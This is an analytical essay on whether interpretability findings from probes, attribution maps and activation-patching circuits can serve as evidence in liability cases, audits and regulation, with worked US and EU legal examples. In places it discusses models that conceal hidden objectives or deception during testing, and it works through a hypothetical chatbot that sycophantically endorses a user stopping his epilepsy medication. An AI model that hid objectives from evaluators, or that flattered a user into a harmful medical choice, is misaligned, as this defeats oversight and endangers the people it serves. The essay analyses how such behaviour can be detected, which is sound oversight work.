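# Could interpretability outputs meet evidentiary standards in audits, liability cases and regulation?

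## Interpretability outputs and the tests applied to evidence

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how a trained model arrives at its outputs. Most current models are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through a long chain of arithmetic. Training sets the numbers in that chain automatically, so no engineer writes down the rule by which a network refuses a request or flags a tumour, and researchers who want to know the rule have to work it out afterwards. An interpretability output is any finding about how a model works that researchers derive from its internals or from how its output depends on its input.

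People outside research have started to take an interest in interpretability findings. An auditor may have to certify that a model is safe to release, a court may have to decide whether a fault in a model injured someone, and a regulator may have to approve a medical device that contains a model. Their evidence comes mostly from behavioural evaluations, which are tests of a model's outputs alone. Whether interpretability outputs could add to that evidence or replace some of it depends on how analysts produce them and on what the law and the audit profession require of any evidence.

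### How analysts make the three main outputs

An attribution map gives each part of an input (a pixel, a word, a data field) a score meant to show how much that part contributed to the model's output. The simplest way to make one is to mask each part in turn and rerun the model. Suppose a classifier gives a probability of 0.9 that a chest X-ray shows fluid around the lung. The analyst masks one small square of the image, reruns the model and sees the probability fall to 0.6, then restores that square and masks the next. Colouring each square by the size of its drop gives a heat map over the X-ray. Other methods, such as Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM, avoid many of the reruns by using the network's equations to calculate how sensitive the output is to each pixel or to each region of an inner layer.

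*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tested two model architectures and three explanation methods at three sites in two countries, and found that the anatomical plausibility of a map did not show whether the decision it accompanied was correct. A plausible map looks reassuring because it highlights an area where a radiologist would also look, such as the base of the lung. Plausibility also differs from faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the model computes. A faithful map may look absurd if the model relies on something absurd.

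A probe is a small classifier that analysts train to detect whether a model's activations carry information about some concept. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes on the way to its answer. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as an example. The analyst collects prompts, labels each by whether the model refused or complied, records the activations at one layer, and trains the probe to predict the label from the activations alone. If the probe predicts well on prompts outside its training data, refusal is "decodable" from that layer. The same method works for deception or any other concept that someone can label.

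A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that, researchers claim, carries out a given behaviour. The usual tool for finding one is activation patching: replace one component's activation with its value from another run, and measure how far the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the procedure with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a language model completes with "Rome". The analyst first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations. Then the analyst runs the Colosseum prompt, but overwrites one component's activation with the saved one from the Louvre run. If the model's preference shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about which landmark is in question. The analyst repeats this for every component of interest. In symbols, the score of a component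 *k* is

Δ(*k*) = F(run with *k* patched) − F(same run, unpatched)

where F measures the behaviour, for instance the gap between the model's scores for "Rome" and "Paris".

Which components patching identifies depends on the second prompt. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would locate the components that track language, and might miss the ones that recall the city. The results also depend on the direction of the patch. Copying activations from a run that works into one that does not shows whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying them the other way shows whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda give a toy case in which a component C responds only if both A and B do. Restoring either one alone achieves nothing, so the sufficiency test misses both, but breaking either one stops the behaviour, so the necessity test finds both. If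 C needs only one of the two, the sufficiency test finds both and the necessity test misses them.

Analysts build a circuit by patching repeatedly. They usually start at the output, find which connections into it matter, and work backwards, a routine that *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) automated. The best-known result comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It attributed most of this behaviour to 26 attention heads, components that move information between word positions. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and others copy the name that remains.

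Wang and colleagues also proposed three checks on a circuit. It should perform the task as well as the whole model (they call this faithfulness), include every component the model uses for the task, and include nothing irrelevant. Their circuit did better than a naive alternative but failed the hardest versions of the tests. Their sense of faithfulness is narrower than the one above because it compares only answers. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) separates behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps match too. A test that looks only at answers cannot distinguish a child who knows by heart that six fours are twenty-four from one who adds them up.

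### Relevance, admissibility, weight and sufficiency

Lawyers assess evidence for relevance, admissibility, weight and sufficiency. Evidence is relevant if it makes a disputed fact more or less likely, and admissible if the court will hear it. Its weight is how much it counts once heard. The evidence as a whole is sufficient if it meets the burden of proof.

Suppose a patient sues the maker of the X-ray classifier, alleging that the model relied on a hospital's text marker in the corner of the image and ignored the lung. An attribution map whose highest values fall on the marker is relevant, but it is admissible only if the judge finds, under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, that the method that produced it is more likely than not reliable. If the judge admits the map, the defence can cross-examine the expert who made it, and the jurors may give it little weight. Even if they fully accept it,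 it may not be sufficient, because the patient must also show that reliance on the marker caused the missed diagnosis. Auditors and regulators have no jury to protect from unreliable evidence, so they tend to assess admissibility and weight together, but they still need evidence that is relevant and sufficient.

Courts have some experience with AI evidence, mostly with model outputs that a party uses as evidence about the world, such as a facial recognition match or a DNA analysis. An interpretability output is evidence about the model. The *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* (Baker and Hobart, 2025) prepares US judges both for AI outputs as evidence and for disputes over how AI systems behave, such as the litigation over social media recommendation algorithms. Draft Rule 707, a proposed federal rule on machine-generated evidence, is about outputs used as evidence about the world.

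Both kinds are at issue when a party challenges the tool behind an output. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) discusses *Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a sentencing court's use of COMPAS, a commercial risk score, did not violate the defendant's right to be sentenced on accurate information. It also compares *Chubbs* and *Pickett*, two criminal cases involving DNA software. The courts applied similar standards but reached opposite results on whether the defence could see the source code. The reliability of the match or score depends on facts about the software, and *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials* (2026) argues that a court cannot meaningfully assess that reliability until someone discloses the software's design, data and validation procedure.

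A model's statements about itself fit neither category neatly. If a chatbot writes that it has no hidden goals, that sentence is an output, but it is about the model. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) argues that the record of inputs and outputs cannot establish that such a report depends on the state it describes. Researchers would have to identify the internal state independently of the report, then change it while holding the prompt fixed. Those steps require interpretability, so on this view an internal finding might one day determine whether a model's self-report counts as evidence.

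### What the Daubert factors would ask

The standard list of questions about an expert's method comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 US Supreme Court case about whether the anti-nausea drug Bendectin caused birth defects. The National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), a chapter in the Federal Judicial Center's guide for judges, the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence, Fourth Edition* (2025), lists five factors: whether the method can be tested or has been, whether it has been peer reviewed, its known or potential error rate, whether standards and controls govern its use, and how widely the scientific community accepts it. The factors are a flexible guide, and no single one is decisive. They bind only federal judges, but they are a convenient checklist for anyone relying on a method they did not invent.

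Ayonrinde and Jaburi make falsifiability part of their definition of mechanistic interpretability, the branch that looks for circuits and other internal causes. But it is difficult to find a test that a wrong explanation would fail, even though analysts can rerun a model as often as they like and alter any number inside it. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) explains why with a short probability argument. Let p(o) be the distribution of everything anyone has observed, and let q(z|o) be a theory that links those observations to some hidden attribute z. Together they give p(o)q(z|o), and summing this over all values of z gives p(o) again, whatever q was. Rival theories about the hidden attribute therefore fit the same observations equally well, and more data of the same kind will not separate them.

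Interventions such as patching help here because they add a new kind of observation. Simple controls also help. Joshi and colleagues point to evidence that automatic explanations of a model's internal features can score well even on random structure, so a high score has little value until the analyst has also run the method on a scrambled network. A stronger control is a planted-behaviour model, which researchers train to have a known hidden property so they can score a detection method against the truth.

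Peer-reviewed interpretability papers can contradict each other, so a judge should be careful about treating publication as a sign of reliability. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper later found that both were partly right, and that they were not comparable because their experimental methods differed. A court that saw only one of the first two papers would have had no warning of this. Contradictory findings pass peer review in other fields too.

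An error rate is how often a method raises a false alarm or misses what it looks for, and it can be measured only where someone knows the truth independently. Probes come closest to having one. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, cite an experiment in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses at a false-positive rate of 1%. Those rates are good, but most flags could still be wrong if deception is rare. If one response in a thousand is deceptive, then among 100,000 responses the probe would catch about 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and also flag about 999 honest ones, so fewer than one flag in ten would be right. It is also unclear how well rates from constructed scenarios apply to a model in ordinary use. For a circuit, an error rate usually can't be measured, because nobody has the true circuit to compare it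 with.

The field is weakest on standards and controls. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found little consensus on how to carry out patching and showed that different choices of metric and corrupted prompt could lead to very different results. Lan and colleagues still find no standardized way to audit such experiments. Attribution maps have a similar problem. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) proposes that medical device makers name their attribution method in the regulatory submission and revalidate if they change it. Otherwise a device cleared with Grad-CAM could reach hospitals with a different method, and clinicians would see explanations that no regulator had checked.

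That proposal fits poorly with other advice. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends that developers combine several methods for a regulatory submission, including some that can make each run 10 to 100 times slower, then use only fast ones such as Grad-CAM in the clinic. This is sensible engineering, but unless the developer has also validated the fast method, it leaves a gap in the evidence, because the explanation on the pathologist's screen comes from a different procedure than the explanations in the submission.

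A method may be generally accepted for one purpose but not for another. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) reports a survey in which 55.8% of respondents had used feature attribution and only 9.3% had used mechanistic interpretability. But 46.5% gave a method's popularity as a reason for using it, and the paper lists the formal definition of an explanation as an open problem. The wide use of attribution maps for debugging is therefore weak support for an expert who wants to use one to prove negligence.

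### Four kinds of claim

A method can do reasonably well on all five factors and still fail to support the expert's conclusion. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), experts argued that industrial chemicals had promoted a man's lung cancer, relying partly on a study of infant mice that had developed a different kind of cancer. The Supreme Court found an "analytical gap" between the studies and the conclusion, and upheld the exclusion of the testimony. Interpretability is prone to this sort of gap because experts can cite a single output in support of at least four different claims.

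| Claim | Example | Evidence that would support it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| An input feature drove a decision | The text marker drove this X-ray reading | An attribution map, plus a rerun with the marker removed | Whether the model uses the marker on other images |
| A mechanism produces a behaviour | These heads pick out "Mary" | Patching in both directions over many prompts | Prompts outside the tested set |
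| The model has a dangerous property | The model has a hidden objective | An internal finding that an intervention or the model's behaviour confirms | How often the property affects what the model does |
| The model lacks a dangerous property | The model has no hidden objective | A search with a known miss rate for that property | Forms of the property that the search would not detect |

According to Joshi and colleagues, an accurate refusal probe supports the claim that refusal is decodable from a layer, but not that the layer computes refusal. An earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. If changing the activations also changes the refusal rate, that is evidence for a mechanism under the tested conditions. It does not prove that the mechanism is the only one, or that it will hold up against a new jailbreak, a prompt designed to get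 past the model's refusals.

A model can also hold information that its outputs don't reflect. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites a clinical study that found a gap of 53 percentage points between how well researchers could detect hazard information in a model's internal representations with a probe and how well the model's outputs reflected it. A hospital that took the probe reading as proof of safe advice would have been badly misled, though the reading would be fair evidence for the much narrower claim that the model held the information.

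Circuits have a comparable limit. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching supports no claims about behaviour outside the prompts the analyst used. GPT-2 small also contains backup heads, which copy the name only after researchers disable the heads that normally do so. The circuit is decent evidence of how the model completes such sentences, but it would be poor evidence that a model without the usual heads had lost the ability. A developer who removed a "dangerous" circuit and declared the danger gone would be making the same inference.

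The evidence required differs most between claims that a model has a property and claims that it lacks one. One confirmed instance can prove that a model has a property, often without internal evidence. If a model produces working malware, for example, that proves it can do so. A claim of absence must hold in every situation the model might encounter. Seth and Sankarapu argue that behavioural evaluation cannot establish that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one. This is a practical case of the probability argument above. They accept behavioural evidence as sufficient for bounds on bias and for the presence of a capability, but regard internal evidence as necessary to show the absence of deception or hidden objectives.

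Internal evidence may not be enough either. When a deception probe detects nothing, this shows that the activations did not resemble the examples of deception in its training data, but a model might represent other forms of deception differently. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* describes the argument that a deceptive system could fake its outputs far more easily than its internal processing, then calls it an isolated demand for rigour because it dwells on the flaws of behavioural testing. The objection seems right as far as it goes. If neither kind of evidence can exclude a hidden objective, the flaws of one don't make the other reliable. Still, a probe might detect deception that behavioural tests miss, so using both could rule out more than either alone.

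There are three positions on this problem. The first is that auditors and regulators should require evidence from inside the model wherever a safety claim goes beyond what behaviour can establish. Seth and Sankarapu want legal texts to limit the weight of behavioural evidence and evaluators to gain access for probes, patching and comparisons of the model before and after training. The second is that high-stakes decisions should not rely on interpretability outputs until researchers have validated the methods and agreed on standards. Lan and colleagues' complaints about the state of the field could be cited in support of this view. The third, closest to that of Konrad and colleagues, is that permission to deploy should depend on verified performance in a specific use, with monitoring and a way to withdraw the permission. Internal findings would serve as leads and as one of several kinds of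 evidence.

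## What courts require of expert evidence in liability cases

None of these positions binds a judge. In a US federal court, a party who wants to tell a jury about a probe or a circuit normally has to call an expert, and the testimony must satisfy Federal Rule of Evidence 702. The rule makes no exception for young fields, so an interpretability researcher must meet the same conditions as a toxicologist or a crash investigator.

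### Rule 702 since 2023

A qualified expert may give an opinion if it will help the jury with a disputed fact, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. Since December 2023 the text of the rule has made clear that the party offering the expert, known as the proponent, must show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets every condition. This standard is called a preponderance of the evidence.

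The Supreme Court had already applied this standard to questions of admissibility in *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987). But many courts had treated the conditions in Rule 702 as questions of weight, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the panel of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules. A judge might notice that an expert had very little data and leave the jury to decide how much that mattered. Under the amended text, the judge must first decide whether the data are sufficient. The judge doesn't have to find the opinion correct, and two experts who disagree can both pass.

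The amendment also changed the last condition from requiring that the expert reliably applied the method to requiring that the expert's *opinion* reflect a reliable application of it. An expert who applies a method properly but overstates the result should now fail this condition. In its note, the committee warned forensic experts against claiming certainty when their method is subjective and advised judges to get an estimate of the error rate where possible.

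Interpretability experts will probably have the most trouble with this last condition. Suppose an expert trains a deception probe on staged lies in English, measures its error rates carefully and runs it without a mistake. The data may be sufficient and the method sound. But an opinion that the model deceived a particular customer in a German sales chat would still be unreliable, because nobody has shown that the probe works on such chats.

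Many injury claims go to state courts, which have their own rules. Some states have copied the federal approach, while courts in others, including New York, ask mainly whether the relevant scientific community accepts the method. Activation patching might do better under that test than under Rule 702, because most researchers in its small field use it and the lack of error rates would matter less. An opponent would reply that the relevant community should include statisticians and others with no stake in the method.

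### The stalled rule on AI evidence

Rule 702 governs witnesses, so it would not clearly apply if a technician ran a facial recognition program and showed the jury its result without knowing how the program works. In May 2025 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) recommended releasing a new Rule 707 for public comment. The first version required machine-generated evidence to meet the conditions of Rule 702 if it would count as expert testimony when given by a witness. The judiciary published the text in August 2025 in the Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure's *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2025), with comments due by February 16, 2026.

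The meeting papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) record two hearings and more than 70 written comments on proposed Rule 707. Opinion was divided. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule in *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*, saying that AI outputs often serve the same purpose as expert testimony. The Washington Legal Foundation argued in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that the rule would probably encourage unreliable evidence. Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers’ Scrutiny* (2026) reported scepticism among the lawyers at the first hearing. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties already present AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases, while a few others saw no problem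 yet to solve.

In May 2026 the committee redrafted the rule. The new version covers "artificial intelligence" instead of everything "machine-generated", because most commenters had found the older term too broad. It requires the proponent to notify the other side before trial. It also ordinarily requires an expert who can explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, and allows other proof only in exceptional circumstances. The committee intends the expert to persuade the judge before trial, after which the jury might see the output alone, so the expert requirement can fit in a rule about evidence offered without an expert.

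The redraft is not in force, and its prospects are poor. The committee chose to consult technology experts before asking for more comments, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put any version of the rule more than three years away. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the October 2026 symposium was to consider whether the rule was necessary at all. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project. The committee has also held back a draft rule on deepfakes because few such disputes have come up. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) gives the survey figure as 15 judges out of 931. If the committee waits for disputes before it makes rules, a special rule for interpretability evidence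 is a long way off.

In the note accompanying the redraft, the federal rule-makers describe how a judge might deal with a model that nobody can explain. The committee lists a lack of interpretability as one reason to doubt AI evidence, along with biased data and use for unintended purposes. If nobody can explain the process, the judge should usually find that the proponent has not shown the method to be reliable. But the proponent can overcome this by having an expert testify about how the system was trained and by showing, for example through validation studies, that it makes few errors.

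The committee seems to have an unusual system in mind, since it describes a machine that has developed the ability to program itself, which ordinary neural networks don't do. But nobody can fully explain how a large network reaches a particular answer either, so on a plain reading the presumption against unexplained systems would apply to most modern AI. The exception for validated systems would then decide most cases, and much would depend on what counts as a low error rate, for which the committee gives no figure.

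A measured error rate can therefore make up for a missing explanation, but the reverse is much less clear. The committee expects judges to consider, among other things, whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances like those of the case, whether someone can reproduce or audit its output, and whether independent bodies have evaluated it. Even an elegant circuit diagram provides none of this evidence. If a proponent offered the diagram as the explanation, the judge would also need some reason to trust the method that produced it, so the original question would arise again for that method.

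Some interpretability outputs might themselves fall under the redraft, which defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. A probe is a classifier, so it fits. Integrated Gradients fits badly, because it is a calculation an analyst performs on a model. Labels that one language model writes for another model's internal features would fit very well. Whether an output fits may matter little in practice, since anyone who offers one will almost certainly call an expert to explain it, and Rule 702 will then apply. But the committee's reasoning about validation would be just as persuasive under Rule 702, and it favours a probe with measured error rates over a circuit without them.

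### A chatbot claim, element by element

Suppose a man with epilepsy has talked to a companion chatbot most evenings for six months. One night he writes that his seizure medicine makes him slow and he has decided to stop taking it. The chatbot suggests that he talk to his doctor. When he insists, it replies that he knows his own body and that stopping is a reasonable choice. Four days after he stops, he has a seizure on a staircase and breaks his hip. He sues the developer, and his lawyers argue that training made the model give in to users who insist, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

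Courts have not settled whether product liability law covers chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), which followed a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the maker of the Character.AI app to proceed insofar as they concerned defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions in it. If the court in the epilepsy case takes the same view, the man has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused his injury. If he also claims negligence, he has to show that the developer knew or should have known of the danger.

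To show that the model is defective, the plaintiff's expert first runs 2,000 test conversations in which a user insists on a harmful medical decision. The model endorses the decision in 12% of them, which is good evidence of a tendency even without looking inside the model. She then finds a direction in the model's activations, meaning a pattern across many of its internal numbers, that is stronger when the model endorses the harmful decision. Subtracting this pattern during the conversation lowers the rate to 3%, while subtracting a random pattern of the same size leaves it at 12%.

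The random pattern is an important control because damaging a network almost anywhere can change what it writes. With this control, the expert has fair evidence that this direction contributes to the tendency, which would help the man answer a defence that the harmful replies were accidents with no common source. She could not say that the direction is *the* cause of sycophancy, since 3% of the conversations still go wrong without it.

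**Causation.** The jury also has to decide why this man got this reply. The sycophancy direction accounts for three quarters of the harmful replies in the expert's tests, but that doesn't show it caused this one, because her tests did not include the man's conversation. The reply followed six months of chat in which he had often complained about doctors and described bad experiences with medicines, and those messages may have produced the answer by a path other than the direction. She can check this by restoring the conversation up to his last message and generating the reply 2,000 times, with and without the direction.

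| Test | Harmful replies, model as released | Harmful replies, direction subtracted | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied conversations with insistent users | 12% | 3% | 75% |
| The man's own conversation | 40% | 30% | 25% |

The last column is a simple calculation. If *p*₁ is the rate of harmful replies in the model as released and *p*₀ is the rate after the change, then

share removed = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

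Courts have used this arithmetic in cases about drugs and chemicals. In 1995, after the Supreme Court sent *Daubert* back, the Ninth Circuit held that the families' statistical evidence had to show that Bendectin more than doubled the risk of birth defects. A doubled risk corresponds to a share of 50%, above which the drug is the more likely explanation for an individual case. The direction quadruples the risk in the general tests, which looks like proof of causation, but raises it by only a third in the man's own conversation, which falls short of the threshold.

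The 25% is a minimum because subtracting the direction might prevent some harmful replies and produce others, and the calculation measures only the net difference. If the developer kept the random numbers that the system used to choose its words that night, the expert could try to replay the actual reply with the direction subtracted. She would also need the exact version of the model, its hidden instructions and its stored memory of the user, and small differences in hardware and software can still spoil the replay. Without these records, a judge could reasonably let her testify about the general tendency but exclude her opinion on the reply the man received, because that opinion would not reflect a reliable application of her method to the facts.

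Interpretability outputs cannot help with the rest of the causal chain. The man still has to show that the reply led him to stop the medicine, even though he had already written that he had decided to, and that stopping it led to the seizure. The evidence for both has to come from his testimony, his messages and a neurologist.

An interpretability output could help show what the developer knew, even if it is scientifically weak. Suppose the developer's researchers wrote a memo before release reporting that a probe had flagged the model for agreeing with users about dangerous medical choices. The man's lawyers can offer the memo to show that the developer had a warning. For that purpose it doesn't matter much whether the probe was right, and the lawyers need no expert to vouch for the method, because the disputed fact is what the developer had read. The developer would ask the judge to tell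 the jury not to treat the memo as proof of the defect itself, a distinction jurors may find hard to follow.

Developers also learn of such problems from user complaints. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after users found it far too agreeable. A jury would probably find a record of complaints like those more persuasive than a probe reading.

In many states, a claimant who alleges a design defect must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The expert might propose the same model with the direction subtracted. She would have to show that this change doesn't make the chatbot much worse in other ways, for example by making it refuse correction when the user is right. Her figures also weaken her case, because the altered model would still have given this man a harmful reply 30% of the time.

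His lawyers might do better to propose a cruder design, such as a filter that replaces any reply about stopping prescribed medicine with fixed advice to see a doctor. If the filter cut the rate in his conversation from 40% to 1%, it would remove 97.5% of it. This design uses no interpretability, and it fits his injury much more closely than the theory about sycophancy. In other cases, interpretability could still provide the alternative design, such as a monitor that uses a probe to decide when to stop a conversation, if the expert can show how often it would interrupt harmless ones.

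### Europe: disclosure and presumptions

If the same man sued in Munich, he might not need an interpretability expert to start his case. *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux* (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026) explains that Directive 2024/2853, the EU's new Product Liability Directive, expressly treats software and AI systems as products. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people, but not for their financial losses. The man would therefore not have to prove what the developer knew. The harm can include medically recognised damage to psychological health, which is important for chatbot claims.

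Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into national law. It covers products that companies place on the market after that date, and the 1985 directive still governs older ones. If a country misses the deadline, a claimant there can't rely on the directive itself against a private company, because the EU Court of Justice held in *Faccini Dori* (1994) that a directive does not by itself create duties for private parties. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can.

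The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the directive helps him, partly through disclosure. Once he has presented enough facts and evidence to make his claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. Such an order could cover existing probe results or circuit studies. The directive's preamble extends disclosure to documents that a company has to create by compiling or classifying evidence it already has. Running a new interpretability experiment seems to go further, and courts will have to decide how far the duty to disclose extends.

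Presumptions can also help the claimant. The court presumes a defect if the developer fails to disclose what the court ordered, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If a defect is established and the damage is of a kind that typically goes with it, the court presumes the causal link. For complex products, the court also presumes the defect or the link if the claimant shows that it is likely but, despite disclosure, would find it excessively difficult to prove. The preamble gives the example of a causal link that a claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system.

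The EU legislature has thus accepted that ordinary claimants usually cannot produce reliable interpretability evidence, and has lowered the standard for them. The developer may rebut any of the presumptions, which gives it a reason to produce such evidence itself. This could be difficult, because rebutting a presumption that the model gives way to insistent users in effect means showing that it lacks this tendency, and absence is the hardest kind of claim to support with an internal method. The developer may find it easier to dispute the causal link, for instance by rerunning the man's conversation on a safer version of the model and showing that the reply is nearly the same.

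Better interpretability could also weaken one of the developer's defences. A developer can escape liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge, judged objectively, did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under the developer's control. This defence will become harder to argue as methods for finding hidden properties improve and spread. Member states can also choose not to allow it.

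The directive doesn't cover every claim. People who lose money to a bad AI trading agent, or who allege that an AI agent discriminated against them, have to use other national or EU law. According to Touati and colleagues, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help with fault-based claims but formally withdrew it on October 6, 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers were divided a year later over whether to bring such rules back.

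European judges also assess evidence differently. Under Germany's Code of Civil Procedure, the judge weighs all the evidence freely and decides whether an allegation is true. There is no jury, and no hearing like the one under Rule 702 to exclude unreliable experts. A report by a party's own expert counts as part of that party's argument, and the court usually appoints a neutral expert on disputed technical questions. The man in Munich could therefore put his expert's findings before the court without much trouble. Persuading the judge might be harder than persuading an American jury, because unless a presumption applies, German law requires the judge to be firmly convinced, not just to find the allegation more likely than not.

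Free evaluation of evidence can strongly favour a claimant when science has no clear answer. In *W and Others v Sanofi Pasteur* (2017), a man developed multiple sclerosis soon after a hepatitis B vaccination, and medical research had neither confirmed nor ruled out a connection. The Court of Justice held that a national court may still find a defect and a causal link from serious, specific and consistent evidence, such as the timing and the lack of any family history, but may not presume them automatically from such facts. A US federal judge might well have excluded the experts in such a case before trial. In Europe, then, a patching result without an agreed error rate could count as one piece of evidence among several.

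In *Boston Scientific* (2015), another European decision, a manufacturer had found that some of its pacemakers and defibrillators might fail. The Court of Justice held that a court could treat every device in the series as defective without proof that a particular patient's device had the fault, given the level of safety patients are entitled to expect. Users of one chatbot release have even more in common than those patients, because they all rely on the same weights, so a reliable finding about the weights concerns every user. Each user would still need evidence, or a presumption, that the defect caused their particular harm.

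### How courts have decided what weights contain

Courts have already had to make findings about the inside of a model in copyright cases. If a model's weights, the numerical values learned in training, contain a copy of a song or photograph, that copy alone may make the developer liable. The parties then dispute evidence about the model, as they would in a case about a hidden objective.

In *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025), the German music rights society GEMA sued over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. The Munich Regional Court concluded that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics, and rejected the company's argument that the models store no particular training data and only reflect what they have learned from the whole set. The court compared the lyrics in the training data with the chatbot's responses to simple requests, and reasoned that texts so long and complex could not have matched by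 chance. It held that the memorisation was a reproduction in the legal sense, even if the text existed only as probabilities spread across the weights.

The court did not need a circuit or probe to reach this result. It inferred what the model contained from its training data and behaviour. This inference is strong, provided that the chatbot did not look the lyrics up online. A circuit showing where in the network the lyrics sit would have added little. Comparing a model's outputs with its training data requires access to that data, which the parties can also dispute. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports news publishers' allegation that OpenAI concealed for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's outputs for their work.

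A week before the Munich decision, the High Court in London reached the opposite legal result in *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), a case about the image generator Stable Diffusion. The judge held that the model was not an infringing copy, because its weights did not store Getty's photographs and never had. Getty accepted that the model held no copies and argued that it could be an infringing copy anyway, so rival experts hardly contested what the weights contained. The two judgments concern different models and different kinds of work, so the opposite results don't show that either court misread the technical evidence.

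*Kadrey v. Meta* (2025) comes closer to a test of whether something is absent from a model. A group of authors sued Meta in California over the use of their books to train its Llama models, and even prompts designed to draw out training data produced no more than about 50 words from any of their books. The judge treated this as evidence that Llama could not reproduce the books in any meaningful amount. The result is reasonable evidence of what users can get out of the model, but weaker evidence of what the weights contain, because a model may hold a passage that the experts' prompts failed to draw out. An expert with access to the weights could also feed the model the real text and calculate the probability it gives to each next word. High probabilities throughout a long and unusual passage would point to memorisation, even if the model had never produced the passage for a user.

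## What auditors and regulators require

The judges in these cases examined a model after a dispute had arisen, when an opposing party could challenge the evidence. Auditors and regulators usually work before any dispute. Most of their evidence comes from the developer they are checking, so they need rules about how far to trust that evidence.

### Sufficient appropriate evidence

Farley and Lansang (2025) write in *AI Auditing* that the field has no universally accepted standards or mandates, and they look to financial auditing for a model. Financial auditors work under International Standard on Auditing 500 (ISA 500), which requires them to obtain "sufficient appropriate" evidence for their opinion on a company's accounts. ISA 500 doesn't bind AI auditors, but it addresses a problem they also face, which is relying on evidence from the company they are auditing.

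IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2023) defines sufficiency as the quantity of evidence and appropriateness as its quality, meaning its relevance and reliability. Auditors need more evidence where the risk of error is higher and less where the evidence is better, but more evidence may not make up for poor quality. Suppose a method for finding hidden objectives misses one in five. If three searches fail independently, the chance that all of them miss the objective is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If they tend to miss the same objectives because the analysts trained all three on the same examples, the chance may still be 20%, in which case the second and third searches add nothing.

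Whether evidence is relevant depends on what the auditor wants to find out. An auditor who suspects that a company has overstated its debts can check the debts in its books. If she suspects that it has left some out, she has to look at later payments and suppliers' statements instead. A developer's claim that its model has no hidden objective is hard to check for the same reason, because studying the circuits it has already found cannot reveal any it has missed.

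The standard offers rules of thumb for judging reliability. Evidence is generally more reliable if it comes from independent sources outside the company or if the auditor obtains it directly. Internal evidence is more reliable if the company has effective controls over how its staff produce it. Management's statements rank low because managers benefit from a favourable opinion and can choose what to tell the auditor. An auditor may learn of a serious error by asking questions, but under the standard, questions alone ordinarily cannot establish that there is none. These rules have exceptions; an independent source may not know the subject, for example, and most of the people who understand how a leading AI model works internally are employed by its developer.

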